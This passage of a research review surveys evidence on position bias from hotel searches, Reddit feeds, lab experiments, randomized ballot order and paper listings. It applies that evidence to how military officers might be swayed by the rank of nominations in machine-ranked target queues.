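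The hotel data don't quite justify this conclusion, because customers chose which pages to open. Those who opened a hotel at position 25 may have been more determined to book than those who opened one at position 2, so a flat booking rate can conceal a trust effect. Suppose casual visitors book 4 percent of the hotels they open and determined visitors book 8 percent. If both groups open equally many pages at the top, but only determined visitors reach the bottom, the booking rate without a trust effect would be 6 percent at the top and 8 percent at the bottom. A rate of 8 percent at both ends would mean that a high rank had raised bookings at the top by a third.

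Ursu's adjustments for the hotel and the trip can't rule this out, because they don't account for how determined each customer was. Comparing the same person's decisions at different ranks would be a better test, but only 7 percent of the searches contained more than one click.

Hotel customers who open a page can also judge the hotel by its pictures, its reviews and their own tastes, so its rank may have little further influence. A target file may contain an unclear image and an uncertain identification, so rank could influence the verdict more, as it seemed to in Guan and Cutrell's factual searches.

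The remedy also depends on officers examining the files they open. A customer usually opens a hotel page out of interest, but an officer might open the thirtieth file only because the software requires it. The log would record every file as opened, even if officers were still less likely to read lower-ranked files carefully.

Requiring officers to open nominations could even make matters worse. An unopened nomination can wait, just as an unopened hotel listing goes unbooked, but an officer who must open it and give a verdict without enough time to read it may approve it without examining it. The hotel experiment supports compulsory opening only if officers also have the time and evidence to judge for themselves. Experiments in which people must judge every item are a more direct test.

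### Choosing and rating Reddit posts

A social media experiment provides a partial test, because it asked people to judge some items they had not chosen. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, each with ten posts. They rotated the order so that the same post could appear at any of the ten ranks while mostly keeping the same neighbors, because a post may look better beside a poor one. Some participants also saw how many upvotes and comments each post had received.

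Participants had two minutes to select one to three posts they wanted to read more about. They then rated six of the ten posts, including the ones they had selected, for relevance, trustworthiness and quality. Each participant did this for three feeds.

The top post received 628 of the 4,733 selections, while ranks 6 to 10 averaged 411 each, about 35 percent fewer. Chan and colleagues estimate that moving a post from the top to the lower half of the feed reduced its odds of selection by about 40 percent, whether or not participants saw upvotes and comments. Odds are the chance of selection divided by the chance of non-selection, so a 40 percent drop in odds means a smaller percentage drop in selections. Both figures compare the lower half with the top post alone, which received many more selections than the second post. The lower half as a whole received 23 percent fewer selections than the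 upper half.

Rank had no statistically significant effect on any of the three ratings. This resembles the hotel result, and self-selection is less of a problem because participants also rated posts they had passed over. But the ratings still overrepresent posts that people had selected, and participants were giving opinions about screenshots, with nothing at stake if they were wrong. They could decide whether a post felt personally relevant without help from the ranking, whereas an officer has to determine a fact about a distant place from incomplete evidence.

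The selection task is less like target approval, because participants could choose no more than three posts, but their explanations are still relevant. When Chan and colleagues asked participants how they had chosen, 550 mentioned the content of the posts and only 27 mentioned position. Rank evidently influenced many people who did not cite it as a reason. An officer's sincere statement that a target's rank played no part in its approval is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

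## Laboratory experiments on satisficing and time pressure

Keane and colleagues suspected that their search users favored the top of the list because of satisficing rather than trust, but they couldn't tell from first clicks alone why someone stopped looking. Laboratory experimenters can learn more because they know how much each option is worth to the participant and can follow the search as it happens.

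### Simon's house seller and the advantage of being first

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), argued that people lack the information and computing power that economic theory assumed they had, so they can't compare every option. He proposed that they set an aspiration level, the minimum outcome they consider satisfactory, and search until they find an option that meets it. His example is a house seller who considers $15,000 acceptable and has to accept or reject each offer before the next one arrives. This seller would take $16,000 even if a later buyer would have paid $25,000.

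Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, express satisficing as a rule for choosing from a list. The person takes the first item that meets a fixed threshold, or the last item if none does.

Suppose each item has a 0.3 chance of being acceptable, independently of its position and of the other items. This is the cascade model with the same merit at every rank, so the share of choices at position *k* is

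P(choice at position *k*) = 0.7ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.3

which gives 30, 21, 14.7, 10.3 and 7.2 percent for the first five positions. The first item gets more than four times as many choices as the fifth, although the items are equally good on average.

These five shares add up to 83.2 percent, because the other 16.8 percent of five-item lists contain nothing acceptable. Under Rubinstein and Salant's rule, the person takes the last item from those lists, which raises the fifth position's share to 24 percent. The advantage of being first also depends on how demanding the person is. If only one item in ten is acceptable, the share falls from 10 percent at the first position to 6.6 percent at the fifth, before counting the lists with nothing acceptable.

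Rubinstein and Salant also prove a result that separates satisficing from trust. Suppose a person would choose the same item from a whole list as they would by splitting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners. They must then be picking the best item by their own preferences and using the order only to break ties. A satisficer's preferences have only two grades, acceptable and unacceptable, so all acceptable items tie. The order decides which acceptable item the satisficer takes, but it never leads them to take an unacceptable item when an acceptable one is available, whereas the trust effect can lead someone to prefer a worse item because it is higher up.

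If officers satisfice and judge validity correctly, the order of a target queue can cause them to miss valid targets near the bottom. It can cause them to approve an invalid target only if they have to approve something and find nothing valid.

### Recording provisional choices

Final choices alone can't show whether someone is satisficing, because any pattern of choices fits some combination of threshold and search order. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, therefore recorded how people's choices changed during the search. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums of money. Each sum was a string of three or seven additions and subtractions written out in words, so finding its value took effort. The values averaged about $4, and the students were paid the amounts they chose in two randomly selected rounds.

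In the main experiment, 76 students had up to two minutes per list and could change their selection at any time. The computer picked a random moment, which the students didn't know in advance, and only the option selected at that moment counted. The students therefore had an incentive to keep the best option they had found so far selected, and their successive selections recorded the search.

Most students moved from lower to higher values, as people do when they evaluate options one at a time and keep the best. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which the 68 students who fit this pattern stopped searching.

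| Options on the list | Stopping value, three operations | Stopping value, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A rule that students stop searching once they find an option that reaches a fixed value correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to continue or stop when the sums were simple and 78 percent when they were hard, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A rule that students search for a fixed time fit poorly, because students who found a high value early stopped early. Caplin and colleagues also considered whether students looked at every option but miscalculated. But errors large enough to explain the final choices would have made students switch to worse options more often than they did.

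The students settled for less when the sums were harder, which makes sense if they dislike the effort. With these prizes, a student holding *x* dollars gains about 4 × *e*^(−*x*/4) dollars on average by working out one more option, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the chance of examination. The average gain is $1.15 for a student holding $5 and 33 cents for one holding $10. A student who would give up 50 cents to avoid working out another sum should stop once they hold about $8.32. If they would give up a dollar, they should stop at about $5.55.

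By the same calculation, the students had no reason to be more demanding with a longer list, because the gain from the next option doesn't depend on how many others follow it, but they were more demanding anyway. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have carried over a habit from everyday life, where looking at more options helps people learn what is available. An officer with the same habit would accept weaker nominations from a short queue than from a long one, although the length of a queue doesn't affect whether a target is valid.

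About 53 percent of the students consistently worked from the top of the screen to the bottom. These students were less likely to find the best option the further down it was, while position had no significant effect on the others. When the sums were hard, students who worked downward selected an option worse than one they had already passed about 42 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for simple sums, which suggests that they skipped some options. An approval at rank 20 is similarly weak evidence that an officer examined the 19 nominations above it.

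### Three seconds to choose a snack

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, set a much tighter time limit. They gave 41 students at the California Institute of Technology three seconds to choose from 4, 9 or 16 pictures of snacks. The students had fasted for three hours and rated all the snacks beforehand, and at the end they could eat one of their choices. An eye tracker recorded what they looked at.

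| Snacks displayed | Snacks looked at, on average | Average length of a first look | Chose the best snack they had looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.37 seconds | 76% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 0.36 seconds | 73% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 0.31 seconds | 69% |

With 16 snacks on the screen, the students looked at only about a third of them. They shortened each look slightly and searched a little longer, but not enough to make up for the larger display. Their choices among the snacks they had looked at suffered much less. A random choice from those snacks would have been the best one only 18 to 30 percent of the time.

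Some of the remaining errors were memory errors. When the best snack students had seen was the last new one they had looked at, they chose it 83 percent of the time, but only 38 percent of the time when they had seen it four snacks earlier. An officer who decides on each nomination before opening the next doesn't have to remember earlier ones in this way.

Pure satisficing did not fit people's choices in this experiment. It predicts that people never stop at a snack below their threshold and always stop at one above it. Instead, the chance of stopping rose gradually with the snack's rating and never exceeded 50 percent, even when time remained. Differences in people's thresholds could explain the gradual rise but not the 50 percent maximum, because everyone should have stopped at a snack with the top rating. Reutskaja and colleagues found a better fit with a hybrid model, in which the chance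 of stopping increases with both the time elapsed and the value of the best snack seen so far.

Participants favored snacks near the center. Among nine snacks, the middle one was almost 60 percent more likely to be chosen than similar snacks elsewhere. Among 16, the four central positions had an advantage of about 25 percent. With four snacks, participants slightly preferred the upper row.

These advantages largely reflect where the students started looking. Before each display appeared, they had to stare at a cross in the center of the screen for two seconds, and 95 percent of first looks in the larger displays went to the central positions. Trust in a ranking is an unlikely explanation, because snack positions were random and the grid was not presented as a ranking. The experiment shows that position can influence choices just by affecting which items people examine. In target software,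 the item that first catches the officer's eye, such as a nomination highlighted on a map, may therefore gain an advantage even if it isn't at the top of the list.

### Fewer items or a lower standard

Time pressure can make people examine fewer items or accept weaker ones. Both changes concentrate choices at the top of the list, but the difference between them matters for approvals. In the earlier list, 30 percent of items are acceptable. If the person has time for only three items, the first three positions keep their shares of 30, 21 and 14.7 percent, and the rest get nothing. If the person instead lowers the standard until 60 percent of items pass, the first five positions get 60, 24, 9.6, 3.8 and 1.5 percent.

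Now suppose the person must give a verdict on every item they reach. If they run out of time after three items, the approval rate stays at 30 percent for those three and the rest are left undecided. If they lower their standard instead, the approval rate rises to 60 percent at every rank. This creates no position bias, but with more time the person would have rejected half of the items they approved. Checking approval records for a rank effect would not detect these extra approvals.

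In these experiments, the evidence that people examine fewer items is stronger than the evidence that they lower their standards. In the snack experiment, the share of snacks that students looked at clearly fell as the display grew. It is less clear that students became easier to satisfy as time passed, because those who had looked at more snacks had usually also found a better one. Reutskaja and colleagues also did not run a condition without a time limit. They note that looks lasted almost 80 percent longer in an earlier experiment with similar snacks, but people in that experiment chose between only two.

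Caplin and colleagues tested a two-minute time limit on a separate group of 29 students, who failed to choose the best sum 39.5 percent of the time. Students without a limit failed 33.7 percent of the time, averaged over the different kinds of list. This comparison doesn't show whether the students with the limit examined fewer sums or settled for less.

In the main experiment, students should have lowered their stopping value as the two minutes passed, because later selections were less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that they did. However, students submitted their choice before the deadline in about 91 percent of rounds, so most were probably under little pressure. An officer nearing the end of a shift might behave differently. If the officer became more lenient, they would apply the lowest standard to nominations at the bottom of the list, which would work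 against the trust effect.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) applies a model of deliberate and intuitive choice to product lists. A person sometimes deliberates, searching the whole list for the best option, and otherwise chooses intuitively, which favors the top. If more time makes deliberation more likely, it should reduce position bias. A satisficer with a fixed standard would still stop at the first acceptable item, however much time remained. Varying the time limit on the same list could therefore help distinguish these two explanations of position bias.

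### Quotas and strike slots

Satisficing produces a rank effect in approvals only when approving one item can prevent the approval of another. Meredith and Salant (2012) make this argument in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* about elections in which each voter can vote for several candidates. A satisficing voter with votes left over must have considered every name and found too few acceptable, so the order did not affect that voter's choices. Order matters only for voters who use all their votes, because they may do so before reaching the bottom of the ballot.

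The same reasoning applies to an officer who has a fixed number of strike slots and works down the list until they run out. This table shows the chances of approval when each nomination again has a 0.3 chance of being acceptable.

| Rank | One slot | Two slots | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 21% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 27.3% | 30% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 19.6% | 30% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 30% |

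Satisficing can still cause position bias when reviewers give a yes or no on each nomination. Simon's house seller also considers offers one at a time, but he stops once he accepts one because the house is sold. If approving one nomination uses up nothing needed to approve the others, and approvals still depend on rank, satisficing over the list can't be the reason.

A maximum number of approvals is also less dangerous than a quota that officers must fill. An officer who judges correctly leaves some valid targets unapproved under a maximum, but under a quota may run out of valid targets and have to approve an invalid one. If the officer must approve one nomination from each list of five, 16.8 percent of lists force an invalid approval, even if the officer never misjudges a target.

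Satisficing can't explain every order effect, even when people can choose only a limited number of options. In California local elections with two or three winners, Meredith and Salant found that the first-listed candidate won about seven percentage points more often than the second. A satisficer who knows they have at least two votes will still have one left when they consider the second name, so satisficing alone predicts no difference between these candidates.

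## Ballots with randomized name order

Elections provide the cleanest field evidence on position bias. Some places order candidates' names by lottery, and others rotate the order from precinct to precinct, so a candidate's position doesn't depend on merit. Officials also publish the results whoever wins, whereas Expedia's data left out every search without a click.

### Lotteries and rotation

California law used to put incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. In 1975 the state's supreme court struck down that rule and rejected alphabetical order, and the legislature introduced a lottery. Ho and Imai (2008) describe the procedure in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. Officials seal each letter of the alphabet in an identical capsule, shake the capsules in a container and draw them one at a time. The letters, in the order drawn,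 form a new alphabet for sorting the candidates' surnames. The lottery is still in use, and the state and Kings County each drew an alphabet on March 12, 2026, for that June's primary (Kings County Elections Department, *Random Alphabet Drawing*, 2026).

In California's city council and school board races, every voter sees the same order. In statewide races, the drawn order applies only to the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the name at the top moves to the bottom and the others move up one place. Texas counties hold their own draws for primaries, so a statewide candidate may be first in one county and last in another. Ohio rotates the names from precinct to precinct.

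Candidates who knew the name order before filing could pick contests in which they would be listed first, so the Center for Civic Design's *Best Practices Ballot Order* (2025) advises officials to publish it only after the filing deadline. The draw must also be fair. Meredith and Salant report that in the Russian regional elections of March 2007, the United Russia party came first on the ballot in 8 of 14 regions after supposedly random draws. Fair draws would have put it first in about two regions, and the chance of eight or more was less than 1 in 2,000. California's draws look fair. Ho and Imai found no sign of manipulation in 23 alphabets, and in Meredith and Salant's data 35.0 percent of first-listed candidates were incumbents, close to the 34.2 percent expected by chance.

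### When a single draw misleads

In any one draw, a candidate may happen to be first in friendlier districts, and such differences even out only over many draws.

Krosnick, Miller and Tichy reported that in California's 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush's vote share was about 9.5 percentage points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last. With seven candidates, each candidate was listed first in only 11 or 12 districts, and the same was true of every other position. Ho and Imai found that the share of registered Republicans varied between these groups of districts in almost the same way as Bush's vote, although the order of names on the ballot could not have affected registration. Most of the apparent position effect therefore came from differences between the districts. When they compared the districts where Bush was first with all the others, his advantage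 was only about one point, which is not statistically significant.

They also object to testing each candidate separately. If each of seven independent tests has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent.

Ho and Imai's results also conflict with earlier research on Ohio. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998), Miller and Krosnick used Ohio's rotation to study 118 races and found large effects even for major-party candidates for Congress. Meredith and Salant note that the estimated advantage of being listed first exceeded the winning margin in four of these races. Ohio has far more precincts than California has assembly districts, so chance differences between groups of precincts should be smaller. The problem with Bush's result therefore doesn't by itself refute the Ohio findings.

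### Party labels and name order

Ho and Imai combined 80 statewide California races from 1978 to 2002, with 473 candidates, to reduce the influence of any one draw. The table shows how many percentage points candidates gained when listed first, compared with their average in all other positions.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
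| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, name order had no detectable effect on the vote shares of Democrats and Republicans, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of about one percentage point. Most voters can choose between these candidates by party. In a primary, all the candidates for a nomination belong to the same party, so voters can't use party to choose between them. Being listed first in primaries gained major-party candidates about two percentage points. In 7 of 59 primaries, the effect may have exceeded the winning margin.

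Ho and Imai's abstract puts the effect in nonpartisan races at three percentage points, between the two estimates in the table. Their only nonpartisan office was superintendent of education, so they can't tell whether the missing party labels or the obscurity of the office explains the difference.

Minor parties' gains from being listed first in general elections were small in percentage points but large relative to their share of the vote. John Hagelin received about 0.1 percent of California's presidential vote in 2000, and being listed first added 0.06 percentage points to his share.

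### Votes gained and elections won

Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied 29,076 California local elections held between 1995 and 2021. First-listed candidates received 33 percent of the vote on average and the others 22.9 percent. Most of this gap comes from differences in the number of candidates per contest rather than from position bias. Each contest has one first-listed candidate, but crowded contests contribute more of the others, and their average share is lower because the vote in those contests is split among more candidates.

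Averaging results across contests of different sizes can make first place look like an advantage even when voters ignore the order. For example, if one contest has two equally popular candidates and another has six, the first-listed candidates receive 50 and 16.7 percent of the vote, an average of 33.3 percent. The other six candidates average only 22.2 percent, because five of them come from the larger contest. When Freeder and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates, the first-place advantage fell to between 1.3 and 1.5 points. Approval records that combine short and long target queues could show a similar false advantage if the long queues contain weaker nominations.

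Being listed first had a larger effect on winning than on votes, raising a candidate's chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Meredith and Salant had found a similar effect in 7,846 city council and school board elections from 1995 to 2008. First-listed candidates won 55.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if order didn't matter, so they won about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise have lost. First-listed winners were also slightly more likely than other winners to lose the next election, which suggests that the order of names had put some weaker candidates in office.

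A small gain in votes can have this much influence because it decides close contests. A small effect on an officer's confidence could work the same way. If an officer approves nominations that seem at least 90 percent certain, and a high rank adds one percentage point of confidence, most approvals would be unaffected, but nominations that would otherwise have fallen just short would be approved.

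### Why estimates range from zero to 19 points

The largest estimates come from Texas. Darren Grant, in *The Ballot Order Effect Is Huge* (2017), used the county draws for ballot order to study the 2014 primaries and runoffs. In contests that voters knew little about, moving from last place to first raised a candidate's share of the vote by nearly ten percentage points. In one contest the effect was 19.4 points, though such an extreme result among many is likely to be partly due to chance.

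These studies use different measures, so the same votes could produce estimates that differ by a factor of two. Suppose a candidate in a five-way race loses 2.5 points with each step down the ballot. Moving from last place to first then adds 10 points, the kind of figure Grant reports. Ho and Imai compare first place with the average of the other four positions, which gives a difference of 6.25 points. Meredith and Salant express the effect on winning relative to the average of all five positions, and the same comparison here gives 5 points.

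Differences in measurement can't explain the rest of the range, because estimates made with the same measure also vary widely by office. In California's Democratic primaries, Ho and Imai's estimates run from 0.6 points for governor to 7.1 for treasurer, although they see no consistent relationship between the size of the effect and the prominence of the office.

The effect of name order varies between contests partly because position mainly influences people who have no other basis for choosing. Suppose moving a candidate from last place to first wins the votes of 20 percent of people with no preference and doesn't affect anyone else. If 5 percent of voters have no preference, the candidate gains one percentage point. If half have none, the candidate gains ten points, even though voters without a preference are no more susceptible. An average over many kinds of contest is therefore of little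 use for estimating the effect in a particular one.

### Low information as an amplifier

Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, examined how the effect of ballot position varies between offices. They theorize that people pay attention when the expected benefit justifies the effort, so voters should rely more on position when an office seems unimportant or the candidates are hard to assess. They used California's name-order lotteries in about 23,000 local elections from 1996 to 2023, with more than 85,000 candidates.

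Candidates listed first gained 1.5 points overall. The gain was 0.9 points in county elections, 1.2 in city elections and 2.0 in elections for special districts, such as those that manage water. It was close to zero for mayors and reached about four points for public finance officers and school superintendents. Firoozi and Carney also measured interest in each office by how often people searched for it on Google. Their estimates imply a gain of 2.3 points for the office that drew the least interest and none for the office that drew the most.

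The lottery randomizes the order of names but not what voters know. Offices that attract little interest may also differ in other ways, such as how many incumbents run or how close the contests are, so comparing offices doesn't isolate the effect of voters' knowledge. Election timing provides another test, because local elections held alongside national ones attract many voters who know little about the local candidates. Freeder and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points in local contests held with presidential elections and 1.1 points in those held separately, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Meredith and Salant also found no significant difference.

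The evidence that low information strengthens the name-order effect therefore comes mainly from the consistent pattern across offices and the contrast between primaries and general elections. The three California local studies are not independent, because they use the same archive of results and cover overlapping periods. The peer-reviewed journal *Political Behavior* published *Alphabet Soup* in April 2026, whereas Firoozi and Carney's August 2025 version is a working paper.

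### When the first name also looks qualified

California ballots show each candidate's occupation and often whether the candidate is an incumbent. Firoozi and Carney found that being listed first added more percentage points to the vote share of candidates with a relevant occupation than to that of other candidates.

| Contest | Gain with the qualification | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| All local offices, incumbent | 2.9 | 0.9 |
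| School board or superintendent, educator | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| City council, city official | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Scale may explain part of this difference. If first place increased every candidate's vote by 5 percent, an incumbent who would otherwise receive 40 percent of the vote would gain two points, while a newcomer who would otherwise receive 20 percent would gain one. But educators and city officials also gained more in contests without an incumbent, and candidates with general labels such as "businessperson" or "retired" gained much less from first place. Firoozi and Carney conclude that many voters read down the list until they reach someone who looks qualified.

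In contests with five to nine candidates, Meredith and Salant found that weak candidates, at the 10th percentile, gained 2.5 points from being listed first, while strong ones, at the 90th, gained 4.4. They compared candidates of similar strength by matching their places in the distribution of votes at each position. These results also count against the idea that uninformed voters simply tick the top box, which would add about the same number of votes to any first-listed candidate. Among Greminger's hotels, the more attractive ones similarly tended to gain more from a high position.

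Satisficing would explain why stronger candidates gain more, but it doesn't fit the differences between positions. Meredith and Salant had already shown that it can't explain the gap between first and second place in elections where voters have several votes and know it. But some voters may not know they have several. In one school board election that allowed three votes, about a quarter of those who voted in the contest used only one. Meredith and Salant therefore calculated that if everyone used a single vote, satisficing should make the gap between second and third place about three quarters as large as the gap between first and second. But candidates won 6.9 percentage points more often in first place than in second, and only 1.4 points more often in second than in third.

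Limited attention may explain this better, because people often give more weight to what they read at the beginning and end of a list. In Meredith and Salant's data, candidates in the middle won 2.5 percentage points less often than expected. Firoozi and Carney found a bonus of 1.4 points for first place and 0.6 for last in contests with at least five candidates. Position bias might likewise hurt nominations in the middle of a long target queue most, so approvals may not fall steadily with rank.

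### Different gains for different candidates

Freeder and colleagues tested whether being listed first helps some groups more than others. They inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, as a voter who knew nothing else about them might. Among non-incumbents, non-white candidates gained 1.9 points from being listed first, and white candidates gained 1.2. The difference between women and men was not statistically significant.

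The ethnic gap was widest in the least Democratic counties, at about three points to one. In two-candidate contests in less Democratic counties, non-white candidates listed second received about three points less than white candidates listed second, but non-white and white candidates listed first did equally well. One explanation is that being listed first draws attention to candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook or resist. Freeder and colleagues describe the county comparisons as exploratory, and dividing the data into so many groups increases the chance of a false positive.

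The average effect of rank in a target queue could similarly hide large differences between types of nomination. If officers readily approved missile launchers at any rank but approved suspected safe houses despite doubts only when they were near the top, the average would understate how much a high rank endangers people in those houses.

### From the polling booth to the target queue

Officers sometimes work in the conditions that produce the largest ballot effects, such as when the target is an unfamiliar building and the file is short. A label such as "command post" might act like a relevant occupation on a ballot and lead an officer to accept the first nomination that has it without checking whether it is correct.

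Unlike voters, the officer also has a reason to trust the order. A targeting system puts a nomination first because it scored well, while California picks the first letter for its ballot order by lottery. Some voters may not know that the order is random, but ballot effects still mostly show the influence of position without any endorsement from a ranking system. If officers believe that the score reflects validity, their trust in it could add to the position bias found in elections.

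Other differences might make officers less susceptible than voters. An officer has a file to read and can be required to give reasons for an approval, while a voter relies on what they already know and never has to justify the choice. On the other hand, voters who know nothing about a contest can leave it blank. In the school board election where many voters used only one of their votes, 46 percent of the ballots examined had no vote in that contest. An officer who must clear the queue may not be able to skip nominations, and could end up guessing on those where rank has the most influence.

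The percentage-point estimates themselves don't carry over to target queues, because vote shares have a fixed total and approvals don't. Ballot propositions are closer to item-by-item approval, since voters answer yes or no to each one and can approve them all. Texas has assigned their order by lottery since 1986, but there is much less evidence on propositions than on candidates.

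## Experts reading lists and assessors judging every item

The participants in the experiments described so far were mostly students, shoppers and voters, who usually had little expertise in what they were judging. Few had to judge every item. Officers reviewing targets have professional training and must decide on each nomination. Researchers who pick papers from a list of new work have comparable expertise in their own field but don't have to look at everything. Assessors who judge documents for search engine tests must judge every item.

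### A weekly list of economics papers

Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) examined whether a paper's place on this list affects how many people read and cite it. The lists averaged 20 papers, and each title linked to a page where subscribers could read the abstract and download the paper.

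The papers appeared in order of their working paper number, which the NBER assigned after staff checks, such as whether the authors had disclosed their funding. Authors couldn't predict how long the checks would take, and the employee who compiled the list said that no author had ever asked her for a particular place. A paper's place depended somewhat on the day of submission and the length of the delay, but neither was related to later citations. Papers by highly cited authors were no more likely than others to come first. The order was therefore close to random, although the NBER didn't deliberately randomize it.

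Feenberg and colleagues reported that first-listed papers received 33 percent more views, 29 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations than the rest. These figures are slightly too low because they were read directly from differences in logarithms, and the exact increases are 39, 34 and 31 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in citations is wide, at about 1 to 69 percent.

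Most of the effect seems to arise when readers decide which papers to open. If a high position also made a paper look better to people who had opened it, the first paper should have had more downloads per view than the others. It had about 3 percent fewer, which could easily be due to chance. This resembles the Expedia result and has the same weakness, because people who opened a paper far down the list may already have been more interested in it.

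Expertise did little to reduce position bias. Being listed first raised views by 32 percent among readers with American university addresses, compared with 40 percent among all readers in the same analysis. Some of these readers were presumably students, but citations come from people who write research papers, and their expertise helps them judge a paper only after they have noticed it.

Feenberg and colleagues think skimming fits the data best, with busy readers looking mainly at the most prominent places. Satisficing would predict a gradual decline down the list, and views did fall by about 1 percent per place. But this decline doesn't explain the first paper's large advantage, or why the last paper received 18 percent more views than its place would predict, about as many as the sixth paper on a list of 20. First place seemed to matter more on long lists and less in July and August, when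 academics may be less busy, but both differences could be due to chance. The second paper also seemed to lose readers when a leading author's paper came first, as satisficing would predict, but this happened in only five weeks.

### The race for first place on arXiv

Physicists post papers on arXiv, an online repository that lists each day's new papers by subject. The lists show full abstracts, so only the first two papers fit on a normal screen. arXiv orders papers roughly by time of receipt, with a daily deadline of 4 p.m. US Eastern time. A paper that arrives just after the deadline therefore appears at or near the top of the next day's list.

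Authors time their submissions to get a high place in the list. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that five times as many astrophysics papers arrived in the first ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour. Dietrich had earlier found that first-listed astrophysics papers received about twice as many citations as those in positions 10 to 40. A comparison with European papers ruled out the possibility that this was because the first-listed papers came disproportionately from North America, where it was still afternoon at the deadline. The remaining explanations were that authors might be rushing their best papers to the top or that a high place might itself attract readers.

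To separate these, Haque and Ginsparg used submission times. They assumed that authors who submitted astrophysics papers in the first ten minutes wanted a high place, and that those who submitted after the first half hour didn't care. They left out the papers in between. Some of the later papers still came first, because few authors had submitted early that day or because arXiv had removed a paper above them. Haque and Ginsparg treated these as having come first by accident. The table shows how much higher median citations (for papers from 2002 to 2004) and median early downloads (for papers from 2002 to 2007) were in first place than in lower positions.

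| Field | Citations, all first-listed papers | Citations, accidental only | Downloads, all first-listed papers | Downloads, accidental only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

In astrophysics, authors' choices account for much of the advantage. Papers submitted in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those submitted after the first half hour. Authors evidently had some idea which of their papers would do well. They also prepared these submissions more carefully: 63 percent stated their institutions, against 43 percent of later submitters. Attributing the whole 83 percent to position would therefore overestimate its effect. In a target queue, a unit that can influence the order may similarly push its strongest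 nominations to the top.

The citation gain for papers that came first by accident is less certain than the NBER result. Only 147 astrophysics papers did so in the three years of citation data. Pooling the first three positions gives 930 papers with a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for all papers in positions 10 to 40. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In the two high-energy fields, Haque and Ginsparg treated every paper submitted after the first 20 minutes as indifferent to position, with no buffer after the cutoff. Papers whose authors aimed for the top but submitted just too late therefore count as accidental, which may inflate those estimates.

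A paper's place on the list lasts only one day, but citations accumulate for years. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers lead to a few early citations, which then attract more. This makes citations a poor independent check on whether the top papers were better. Approvals are likewise a poor check on a machine's ranking if the ranking has influenced them.

In a second study, *Last but not Least* (2010), Haque and Ginsparg found that papers near the end of the high-energy physics lists also gained almost as many readers and citations as papers near the beginning. Together with the NBER's last-place gain and the smaller bonus for last-listed candidates in California, this suggests that people sometimes overlook the middle of a list more than its end.

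### Assessors who must judge every document

To compare search engines, researchers collect the documents that several engines return for each query and have assessors judge whether each one is relevant. Each judgment concerns a single document, just as an officer's approval concerns a single target, and an assessor may find any number of documents relevant.

Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, studied how document order affects assessors' work. They wrote 50 queries about things they wanted to know, which gave 10,333 documents to judge, or about 207 per query. For a randomly chosen half of the queries, whoever wrote the query worked through a machine-ranked list that put the documents returned by the most search engines first. For the other half, the documents were in random order. The assessors did not know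 which kind of list they had.

The machine ranking was good, with relevant documents clustered near the top. Assessors using it found their first relevant document in 80 seconds on average, compared with 121 seconds in random order. They spent about the same time per document in both conditions (26 and 27 seconds) and judged almost the same share relevant (31.0 percent in ranked order and 30.5 percent in random order). The order therefore seems to have had little effect on how lenient the assessors were overall, although the comparison is rough because the two halves contained different queries.

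Equal totals can still hide position bias. If assessors overrated ten documents at the top of a list and underrated ten at the bottom, the share they found relevant would stay the same. An earlier, larger study by Sakai's team tested for this more directly by having assessors judge the documents for 160 queries in both kinds of order. The team reported that assessors who worked from ranked lists tended to favor documents that many search engines had placed high. Because assessors judged the documents one by one, this bias can't come from leaving the lower ones unopened or from choosing between documents.

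The bias was apparently modest. The same study found no practically important difference between the two orders in how often assessors agreed. A smaller experiment by Damessie and colleagues in 2018 pointed to higher agreement with ranked lists, but it covered only eight topics with 30 documents each. Higher agreement also wouldn't necessarily mean better judgments, since two officers who approved everything in the top half of a queue and rejected everything in the bottom half would agree perfectly without reading any files.

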